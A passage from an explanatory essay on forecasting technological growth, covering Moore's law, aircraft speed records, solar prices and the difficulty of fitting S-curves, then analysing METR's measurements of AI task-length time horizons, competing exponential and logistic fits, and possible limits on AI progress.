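| 15 | 100 | 924 | 759 | 924 |
| 20 | 100 | 993 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 25 | 100 | 999 | 9,241 | 9,241 |

In the first twenty years the best available performance rises a hundredfold, doubling every three years on average. An expert on method A could correctly say in year 5 that it was nearly exhausted, yet the best available performance would be ten times higher ten years later. Method C would have been easy to dismiss in year 5, when it was seventeen times worse than A. But growth ends soon after year 25 unless a fourth method is ready. Real chips improved more smoothly than this, because printing, transistor design and materials did not all reach their limits at the same time.

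### The rising cost of each doubling

Keeping up with Moore's law took more and more people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Chip density kept growing by about 35 per cent a year, while the number of researchers needed to sustain that growth rose more than eighteenfold from the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level, or by 6.8 per cent a year. The same economists found a similar decline in agriculture, where research productivity in raising crop yields fell by about 5 per cent a year.

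The result depends on counting an idea as a fixed percentage improvement. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity rose enormously. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is a convenience and that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, which is the right question for anyone extrapolating an exponential curve.

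Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how density would have grown if the research staff had stayed at its early-1970s size. If research productivity depends only on how far density has already risen, density would have grown about a thousandfold over 43 years instead of three-millionfold, and by the end it would have been doubling every eight years instead of every two. Such growth keeps slowing but has no ceiling, so it is neither exponential nor an S-curve. Exponential growth can therefore slow because its funding stops growing, long before it reaches any physical limit.

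### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Clock speed is the number of basic steps a processor takes each second. Intel's first processor, from 1971, ran at about 740,000. By late 2004 the company was selling one that ran at 3.8 billion, an average of one doubling every 2.7 years. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached only about 6 billion, and only in short bursts.

The cause was heat. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly

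P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Each new generation of chips made transistors about 30 per cent shorter and narrower, so that twice as many fitted on the same area. Capacitance and voltage also fell by about 30 per cent, which let engineers raise the speed by 40 per cent while halving the power per transistor. With twice as many transistors, the chip as a whole ran no hotter. But below a certain voltage transistors leak too much current, and around 2005 engineers could no longer lower it much. With a constant voltage, the same step doubles the heat in every generation, and five such steps multiply it by 32.

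Engineers could foresee that heat would limit clock speeds. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then an Intel executive, warned that on existing trends chips would within a few years give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. Intel still designed its processors of the time in the hope of reaching 10 billion steps a second. Gelsinger's warning came from knowledge of how transistors work, whereas a curve fitted to past clock speeds would have supported Intel's hope, since growth had, if anything, been speeding up.

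Transistor density kept doubling after 2005, while another measure of chip performance flattened. Manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helps with any work that can be split into parallel parts, including most of the arithmetic behind AI. Density growth has slowed too, though much less abruptly. In 2015 Intel said that its doublings were taking closer to two and a half years than two.

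### Aircraft speed records

Progress slows when a technology nears its physical limits, as it did with propeller aircraft. In 1939 a German piston-engined aeroplane flew at 469 miles per hour, and fifty years later the record for the type was 528. The tips of a propeller move through the air faster than the aeroplane does, and as they approach the speed of sound, drag rises steeply and the propeller loses efficiency. Jet engines don't have this problem, so aircraft speed records kept rising.

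AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of technological trends by a group that studies the future of AI, includes airspeed records from 1903 to 1976. The records rose by about 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, when the British Fairey Delta 2 became the first aeroplane to set one above 1,000. That flight raised the record by as much as 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. The records then rose by 129 miles per hour a year, reaching 2,070 in 1965. At that pace, the record would have been nearly 10,000 miles per hour by 2026. It is still 2,193, which an American SR-71 spy plane set in July 1976.

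Part of the reason is that fast flight heats an aircraft. Air that comes to rest against the nose warms to about

T = 217 × (1 + 0.2 × M²)

where T is in kelvin, M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound, and 217 kelvin (−56 °C) is the temperature of the air at high altitude. At twice the speed of sound the result is about 117 °C, which aluminium can just about withstand for long periods. At the SR-71's record speed it is about 420 °C, and its builders had to use titanium. At five times the speed of sound it is over 1,000 °C.

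Higher speeds were still physically possible. In 1967 a rocket plane released from a bomber briefly flew at over 4,500 miles per hour. But few buyers wanted to pay for such speeds. Missiles could deliver weapons faster than any aeroplane, and satellites took over much of the spying. The supersonic airliner Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, and many countries banned it from flying supersonically over land because of the noise. It retired in 2003, and today's airliners fly slightly slower than some 1960s airliners did. Speeds stopped rising largely for economic reasons, so a forecaster would have needed to predict demand as well as engineering.

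### Solar power and its forecasters

Solar panel prices, by contrast, fell for decades. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that panels cost $256 per watt generated in full sunlight in 1956, or about $1,910 at 2013 prices. By 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt, and the price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980.

The two researchers projected that the price of solar panels would probably keep falling at the same rate, to about 15 cents a watt in 2030. They gave a 5 per cent chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for around 10 cents a watt, so even extrapolating the trend was too cautious. Those manufacturers were selling at a loss, however, because they had built too many factories.

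Official projections of how many panels the world would install were much less accurate. Through much of the 2000s and 2010s, the main scenarios in the annual *World Energy Outlook* of the International Energy Agency, an organisation that advises governments, showed yearly installations levelling off almost immediately. The world installed about twenty times as much solar capacity in 2023 as in 2010, a doubling roughly every three years. The agency has replied that its scenarios were never forecasts, because they show what happens if governments add little to their announced policies. This is a fair defence of the modelling, but many readers used the scenarios as forecasts, and they were too low year after year.

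*The manifold problems of technology forecasting* says that most technology forecasts promise too much, but it lists railways, cars, computers and mobile phones among the technologies that spread further than people expected. Anyone who distrusted all optimistic forecasts would also have been badly wrong about solar power.

### What early growth reveals about the ceiling

The difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 1 (100 per cent) a year. If it follows a logistic curve with ceiling L, its level after t years is

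y = L / (1 + (L − 1) × e^(−t))

| Years | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 6 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| 8 | 97 | 749 | 2,981 |

After two years, a ceiling of 1,000 lowers the curve by less than 1 per cent, a gap that almost any measurement error would hide. After eight years, the curve without a ceiling is four times as high as the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and thirty times as high as the curve with a ceiling of 100.

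A rough estimate of the ceiling still helps predict when the inflection point will come. On these curves, it comes after 4.6 years with a ceiling of 100 and after 6.9 years with a ceiling of 1,000. Raising a distant ceiling tenfold always delays the inflection point by about 3.3 times the initial doubling time. If a quantity initially doubles every ten years, a tenfold error in the ceiling shifts the predicted date by about 33 years, but if it doubles every four months, the shift is only about 13 months.

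*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that it is generally hard to estimate a growth curve's ceiling from early data. Early data reveal a lot about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling, and the reverse is true of data from after the inflection point. Estimating the ceiling is even harder if the curve may not be logistic. In one of the paper's examples, growth is exponential until it reaches half the ceiling and then starts to slow, so even perfect measurements from before that point would be the same whatever the ceiling.

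They also simulated two epidemics in a population where one tenth of people differed from the rest in immunity and in how soon they became infectious. In one epidemic, three quarters of people were immune from the start, and in the other only 1 per cent were. The case numbers were indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverged sharply. The early cases came mostly from the small group and revealed almost nothing about the large one. The spread of a new technology may follow a similar pattern if enthusiasts adopt it first.

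### Peak oil and the inflection point that is always near

People who fit a logistic curve to early data tend to mistakenly put the ceiling at about twice the present level. Because the curve's inflection point is at half the ceiling, this places the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted curves to a simulated epidemic as it grew, and the predicted inflection point kept moving later with the date of the forecast until the epidemic reached its actual inflection point.

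The main historical example is "peak oil". The geologist M. King Hubbert assumed that the total amount of oil ever extracted would follow an S-curve. Yearly production is the slope of that curve, so it should form a bell shape that peaks at the S-curve's inflection point. In 1956 he predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970, which made the method famous, but world production went on rising, and other forecasters have kept predicting an imminent peak. The peak is hard to predict even though the data are plentiful and everyone agrees that the supply is finite, because the amount worth extracting depends on price and technique. In 2018 American production passed its 1970 peak after companies learned to extract oil from shale rock.

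Covid-19 forecasts went wrong in the same way. One peer-reviewed study from July 2020 predicted that the pandemic would peak that October, with about 14 million infections in total. A year later, when Sandberg and colleagues were writing, the real number was at least ten times as high.

A curve that fits past growth well can still predict future growth badly. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier generated data from an S-curve, added random errors and had a computer find the best-fitting S-curve as more points came in. Even though the data came from an S-curve, the fitted curve was still wrong with more than 40 points and matched the true one only once growth was levelling off.

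Independent knowledge about a growth curve improves estimates of its ceiling more than additional early data does. Sandberg and colleagues fitted curves to five noisy points from before the inflection point of an S-curve with a ceiling of 1, and did this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. These averages make the estimates look better than they should, because the fits allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. It is most useful to know the limit itself, such as the number of households that could own a product or the voltage below which a transistor leaks. When the limit is unknown, Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating a fitted ceiling as a lower bound in most cases, and this is sensible for S-curves fitted to AI data too.

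If early data cannot show where growth will level off, they also cannot rule out that it will, so they do not justify extrapolating exponential growth indefinitely.

### Surveys of many technologies

Chips, aircraft and solar panels are famous, so they may not be typical. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas by making forecasts using only the data available at a past date, then comparing them with what happened. One formula fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the final ranking.

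Two simple formulas did well. A generalised Moore's law has cost falling by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, has cost falling by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but the two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls at a rate m and cumulative production grows at a rate g, each doubling of production cuts the cost by the fraction

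1 − 2^(−m/g)

For example, if cost falls by 10 per cent a year while production grows by 30 per cent a year, each doubling makes the product about 21 per cent cheaper.

If production stops growing exponentially, the yearly fall in cost slows under Wright's law but continues at the same rate under Moore's law. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate, and the two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction. Past data therefore don't show whether progress would keep its pace if investment stopped growing. The research effort behind computer chips suggests that it would slow.

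Farmer and Lafond measured how quickly such forecasts go wrong. They made over 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, each time projecting the average change of the previous five years up to twenty years ahead. In their basic model, the expected squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used. The first term comes from new surprises adding up, and the second from having misjudged the trend at the start. With five past changes, the typical error ten years ahead is 5 times the error one year ahead, and twenty years ahead it is 9 times as large. Real errors grew at about this rate but were larger throughout, because good years tended to follow good years and bad years bad ones. Fast-improving technologies were also less predictable than slow ones.

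Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in these forecasts up to 11 years ahead. The forecasts would have been far too optimistic if trends usually flattened soon after people noticed them, so this is good evidence that an established cost trend usually lasts another decade. Beyond 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though they had much less data. The evidence is also weaker for longer periods because well over half the technologies were chemicals whose records stop by 1972. The data can't show whether those trends flattened later. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which those would be.

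Trends can also jump upwards. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. Twelve of the trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one clear jump of more than 100 years. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought about 7,000 years' worth of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. The 32 per cent figure is best read as an upper limit, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. An informal survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, counted "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

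Many trends stayed smooth even when the underlying technology changed completely. Between 1840 and 2015, engineers went from telegraph wires to optical fibre, but the capacity of telecommunications lines multiplied by the distance they covered never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. The rating of the best chess program also showed no jump that large between 1984 and 2018.

Whether data show a jump can depend on the curve one expects. If progress is assumed to be linear or exponential, the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 shows eleven jumps by one measure and six by another. But the data also fit a curve whose percentage growth rate keeps rising, and against that curve neither measure shows a jump of more than ten years' progress.

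## The length of task AI can complete: exponential or S-curve

The best-known growth curve in AI comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, which measures the length of task that AI systems can complete. That length has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Some researchers think the growth has sped up, while others have fitted an S-curve to the same measurements and put its inflection point in the past. As with chips and aircraft, early data don't show where growth will level off. With AI, researchers also have no agreed unit of capability, and the shape of a curve depends on the unit.

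### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, defines a system's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people take to do tasks that the system completes with 50 per cent probability. The system usually works several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works on its own for two hours.

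The current test contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An easy task is looking up a fact, and a harder one is training a program that sorts data into classes. A scoring program checks the answers. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, to find out how long they take people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that typically about four people try each task and that METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

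Each AI system attempts every task about six times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When METR first tested GPT-5, a model from the company OpenAI, it found a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted on the online forum LessWrong. Together they give a b of about 0.81. By the formula, GPT-5 then had a 36 per cent chance at a task twice as long as its horizon and a 26 per cent chance at one of eight hours. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, but it describes one system at one time. It has no bearing on whether progress over the years follows an S-curve.

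When a system succeeds on half its attempts overall, its success rate usually varies widely from task to task. METR's web page for the series, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are self-contained, and the people who try them start with little background, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project could be much faster.

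### From four minutes to sixteen hours

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its original test with a larger one, so the table states which version each value comes from.

| AI system | Released | 50% horizon | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | New |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | Original |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | Original |
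| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | New, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | New, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | New |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | New |

GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half between the two versions, although the system had not changed. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 systems it had tested, and most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error, which shows how wide those margins were. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20 per cent. The January figures in the table predate this correction. With a doubling time of three months, a 20 per cent cut equals about one month of progress, so it hardly affects the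 trend.

The original paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. On the January 2026 figures, it was 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, every four months by 8, and every 89 days by 17. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 180-fold in 35 months, an average doubling time of between four and five months.

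By then the test was running out of long tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). To estimate the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. If a system completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of failures. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The last point in the series is therefore a lower bound, and it can't show whether growth was steady, speeding up or slowing down.

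The estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the series to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had completed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would more than double or halve them. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would understate how long those tasks take, and the true doubling time would be different. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

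In November 2026 METR published a new version of the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new test includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR still found exponential improvement on tasks where a program can check the answer, but results were weaker where success depended on judgment. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

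### An S-curve through the same data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most detailed case that METR's curve could soon flatten. It fits a logistic curve to the time horizons, in minutes, of the 15 systems that had led METR's original test, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025. METR had rejected a logistic fit because it saw no sign of slowing growth, and because small differences in early data can change the fitted ceiling enormously.

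Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, where missing by 20 per cent counts the same for every system. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes and then scored both curves in minutes, which favours their S-curve. Missing by 20 per cent is less than a minute for GPT-4 and 27 minutes for GPT-5, so once squared, the GPT-5 error counts more than a thousand times as much. The score therefore depends almost entirely on a few systems from 2024 and 2025.

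Another of their results confirms this. They fitted a more flexible exponential model, which contains METR's simple exponential as a special case. If both fits had minimised the same errors, the flexible model could not have had a larger error. Its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve, because they had fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They also tested each curve on the data used to fit it, which favours curves with more parameters.

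The paper doesn't give the S-curve's ceiling, but it can be estimated roughly from the inflection point, where a logistic curve is at half its ceiling. On that date, 6 June 2025, the leading systems were between o3's 92 minutes and Grok 4's 110, so the ceiling would be about 200 minutes, or nearly three and a half hours. The new test gave GPT-5 a horizon 1.56 times as long, and scaling the ceiling by the same factor makes it a little over five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the preprint came out, so the S-curve failed as a forecast almost immediately. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

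Ge and colleagues had a second model, which is more interesting because it includes a reason for the slowdown. They divide a system's ability into a base component, which comes from training on large amounts of text, and a reasoning component, which comes from training the system to work through problems step by step. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced the latter in September 2024. Each component follows its own S-curve, and the two multiply:

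h = c₁ · B · (1 + c₂ · R)

where h is the horizon, B is base ability, R is reasoning ability (zero for systems without it) and c₁ and c₂ are constants. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. On this account, progress looked continuous because reasoning took over just as base ability was slowing.

Until July 2026 this model and METR's seven-month exponential gave similar forecasts, and both were too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 3 hours 34 minutes would have given about six and a half hours by February 2026, roughly half of what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. METR's November update shows no sign of a bend in June 2026 either, at least on tasks that a program can check.

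The theorem in the paper does not depend on these fits. Suppose overall ability is the product of k components, each following the same S-curve but starting at evenly spaced times. Before the first component reaches its inflection point, the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. The growth rate falls by 1 as each component matures, so with three components it drops from 3 to 2 to 1 and finally to nearly zero. With a fixed set of components, percentage growth can only slow. To keep it constant, researchers must add new components as fast as the old ones level off, much as chip makers did with each new way of printing transistors.

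Ge and colleagues concede that this conclusion is built into the model, which assumes that every component levels off and that components multiply. The METR data don't confirm either assumption. But the model turns a vague dispute over curves into a question engineers can study, namely whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming. The paper's stated aim was only to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, which results from the next few systems didn't contradict, and it described continued exponential growth as plausible.

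### Eight curves and data they had not seen

A better test is to forecast from past dates, as Nagy and colleagues did with technology costs. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with eight curves. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. The slowest-growing curve was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Another used separate straight lines for systems with and without reasoning.

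Epoch applied the curves to four measures of capability: METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined score from several mathematics tests, results on a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one number.

Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, and the pair of straight lines predicted those three best overall. Systems with reasoning started higher and improved two to three times as fast as those without. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests that this is because the puzzles allow only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their systems for those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from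 before reasoning, which makes a change harder to detect.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in both, so companies can train systems by reinforcement learning. In this method, a system makes many attempts and adjusts towards those that succeed. Progress may not have accelerated in work that is hard to check, and METR's November results on judgment suggest Epoch was right to be cautious.

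The study also couldn't have found an S-curve, because none of the eight curves levels off. Two of them could have shown a slowdown, since they allow a second straight line with a gentler slope, but they showed a speed-up instead. Epoch's result is strong evidence that progress sped up around 2024, but only weak evidence about when it will stop. Epoch agrees with Ge and colleagues that reasoning caused the recent gains, but they disagree about what comes next, and six-month forecasts can't resolve that disagreement.

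### Points or hours

On Epoch's index, the leading systems have improved along fairly straight lines, while in hours their horizons have grown exponentially. Both descriptions can be true of the same progress. The index uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to score students and exam questions on one scale. The chance that a system answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

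where θ is the system's ability, d is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. Adding a fixed amount to θ always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. In METR's formula, multiplying the horizon h by a fixed factor does exactly that. A constant number of points therefore corresponds to a constant multiple of hours, as adding a constant to a logarithm does.

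Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the index corresponds to a doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical system that gains 15 points in a year.

| Month | Index | 80% horizon | Hours gained since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1 hour | |
| 4 | 145 | 2 hours | 1 |
| 8 | 150 | 4 hours | 2 |
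| 12 | 155 | 8 hours | 4 |

Progress looks steady in the second column and explosive in the third, which is why Epoch took the logarithm of METR's horizons before fitting its curves. An exponential on that scale would mean that the doubling time was shrinking exponentially.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to both columns. The claim that AI capability grows exponentially requires a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for capability. Test scores can show that one system is better than another, but not how many times better. This objection is correct, and it applies equally to claims that progress is slowing. METR's figures still mean something, because hours of human work matter in practice. If a horizon doubles from one week to two, an employer can hand over longer projects, whether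 or not the system has become "twice as capable".

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated each task's difficulty from which of 26 AI systems had solved it. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A task that takes a person 20 minutes was hardly more difficult for the AI systems than one that takes 4.

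A small gain in ability can therefore move a system's horizon across that whole range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters most for systems of GPT-4's generation, which have horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of them, the new estimates fall outside METR's margins of error. The strongest recent systems have horizons well above the flat range, and for them the old and new methods nearly agree. Nguyen and Fithian also compared the methods on tasks held out of the fitting. Their method scored better on all 12 measures, though for most individual systems the difference could be due to chance.

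Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They found that their model's ability scores, once rescaled, match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's method averages over the flat range instead of following it, so its chart tracks ability well even where the horizons it gives in hours are wrong.

Tasks now in the test take people up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond that. A month-long task might be far harder for AI than a week-long one, because it requires remembering decisions and noticing mistakes made long before. The length of task AI can complete would then level off even if its ability kept rising at the same rate. Alternatively, a system that can organise a week's work might need little extra skill to organise a month's, and that length would then rise sharply without any great advance in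 ability.

METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. It found similar exponential trends outside software, but with different horizon lengths. On tests of video understanding, the time a task took humans poorly predicted whether AI could do it.

Naam himself objects that the chart exaggerates what AI can do in actual work. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI succeeds at tasks inside their companies. From these he calculates an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's series through Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap is expected, because an expert doing familiar work may need only a tenth of the time METR's test-takers need. If the real-work horizon and the METR-based estimate both doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay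 of about 20 months. But Naam finds that between June and October 2026 the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than forecast. This finding covers only four months at one company, and his figure for OpenAI includes an adjustment for faulty or ambiguous tasks. If growth in real work stays slower, though, the gap will widen, and METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to how soon AI can take over whole jobs.

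### How long an unexplained trend should last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people use S-curves as an excuse to stop thinking. He grants that every exponential must eventually flatten, but points out that it need not flatten just when someone analyses it. His examples include solar projections that kept levelling off too early and the paper by Ge and colleagues.

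Alexander would prefer to forecast a trend by understanding what drives it. For anyone who doesn't understand it, he proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The reasoning is that an observer is unlikely to arrive at the very beginning or the very end. If a trend has lasted T years, the simplest version of the rule gives the probability that it lasts at least s more years as

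T / (T + s)

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, so T is 7. The trend then has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22 per cent chance of ending within two. He concludes that people who expect AI to level off before it becomes dangerous must explain either what will stop it or why this default is wrong.

The result depends heavily on where the trend begins. The faster growth that Epoch found began with reasoning models in late 2024. That makes the trend about two years old, so the same formula gives it a 50 per cent chance of ending within another two. The seven-month doubling trend that METR first reported arguably ended in 2024, when growth sped up. Lindy's law provides no basis for choosing between these trends.

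It also depends on measuring a trend's life in years. Seven more years of doubling every four months would be 21 doublings. Starting from 16 hours, that gives tasks that would take one person almost 17,000 years of full-time work. The formula doesn't take into account whether companies could pay for such growth or whether tasks of that length exist. People also didn't begin to study METR's chart at a random point in the trend. They did so because the growth was already spectacular, which may be more likely late in a trend than early.

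Still, the rule helps correct the habit of placing the inflection point at the present day. Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts broadly support it, since established trends usually lasted about another decade. But aircraft speeds show that the rule can also mislead. In 1965, after nine years of fast growth, the formula would have given that growth only an 18 per cent chance of ending within two years, yet the record has risen by just 6 per cent since 1965. Someone who knew about heat, fuel and missiles could have made a better forecast than the formula, and people also know a good deal about what AI progress requires.

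### What could bend the curve

Spending on training may be the first limit. Suppose a developer has to spend four times as much each year to keep the horizon doubling every four months. A budget of $1 billion would pass $1 trillion in five years. If spending then grew by only 20 per cent a year and nothing else improved, the horizon would double about every two and a half years. Growth would slow sharply, although AI would still be far from any maximum task length.

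Better methods can make up for some of this, and AI now helps researchers find them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and attributed most of a recent acceleration there to AI, although Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that instead attributes much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, the acceleration will fade when budgets stop growing so fast.

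Electricity takes longer to obtain than money. If each year developers use four times as much computing and chips do 40 per cent more work per unit of energy, power consumption nearly triples annually. The successor to a 100-megawatt data centre would need about 2,300 megawatts three years later, more than two large nuclear reactors produce. Developers can build their own power plants, as many factories did before 1910, but turbines and grid connections also take years to obtain.

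One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one in the Netherlands, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. Both have time to expand if demand grows gradually, but a war or blockade could cause a sudden drop in supply that no curve fitted to past data would predict.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no major obstacle at Anthropic in algorithms, computing or data for the following twelve months. METR had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the visit. Twelve months is also only three doublings at the recent pace, so a limit that arrives in two years would be consistent with METR's findings.

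Longer tasks may themselves become an obstacle to progress, because a project that takes weeks to carry out and months to judge provides few attempts for reinforcement learning. Companies might get round this by training on shorter pieces of work, but that only helps if the skill of combining the pieces can be learned in the same way.

Finally, people could decide to slow down. In 2026 Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown in developing the most advanced models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed. A pause delays growth without lowering the ceiling. If the horizon doubles every four months, six months without progress leaves it at about a third of what it would otherwise have been.

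If companies keep training better systems but wait longer to release them, METR's series could flatten while capability inside the laboratories continues to grow, because the series covers public models. By October 2026, Anthropic had finished training three newer models that it had not released.

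## The spread of generative AI since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first generative AI product with a mass audience, in November 2022. Americans have since adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, but they use it for only a small part of their working hours. Firms have adopted it more slowly than individuals, and national statistics do not yet show a clear effect on productivity.

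### How long earlier technologies took to arrive

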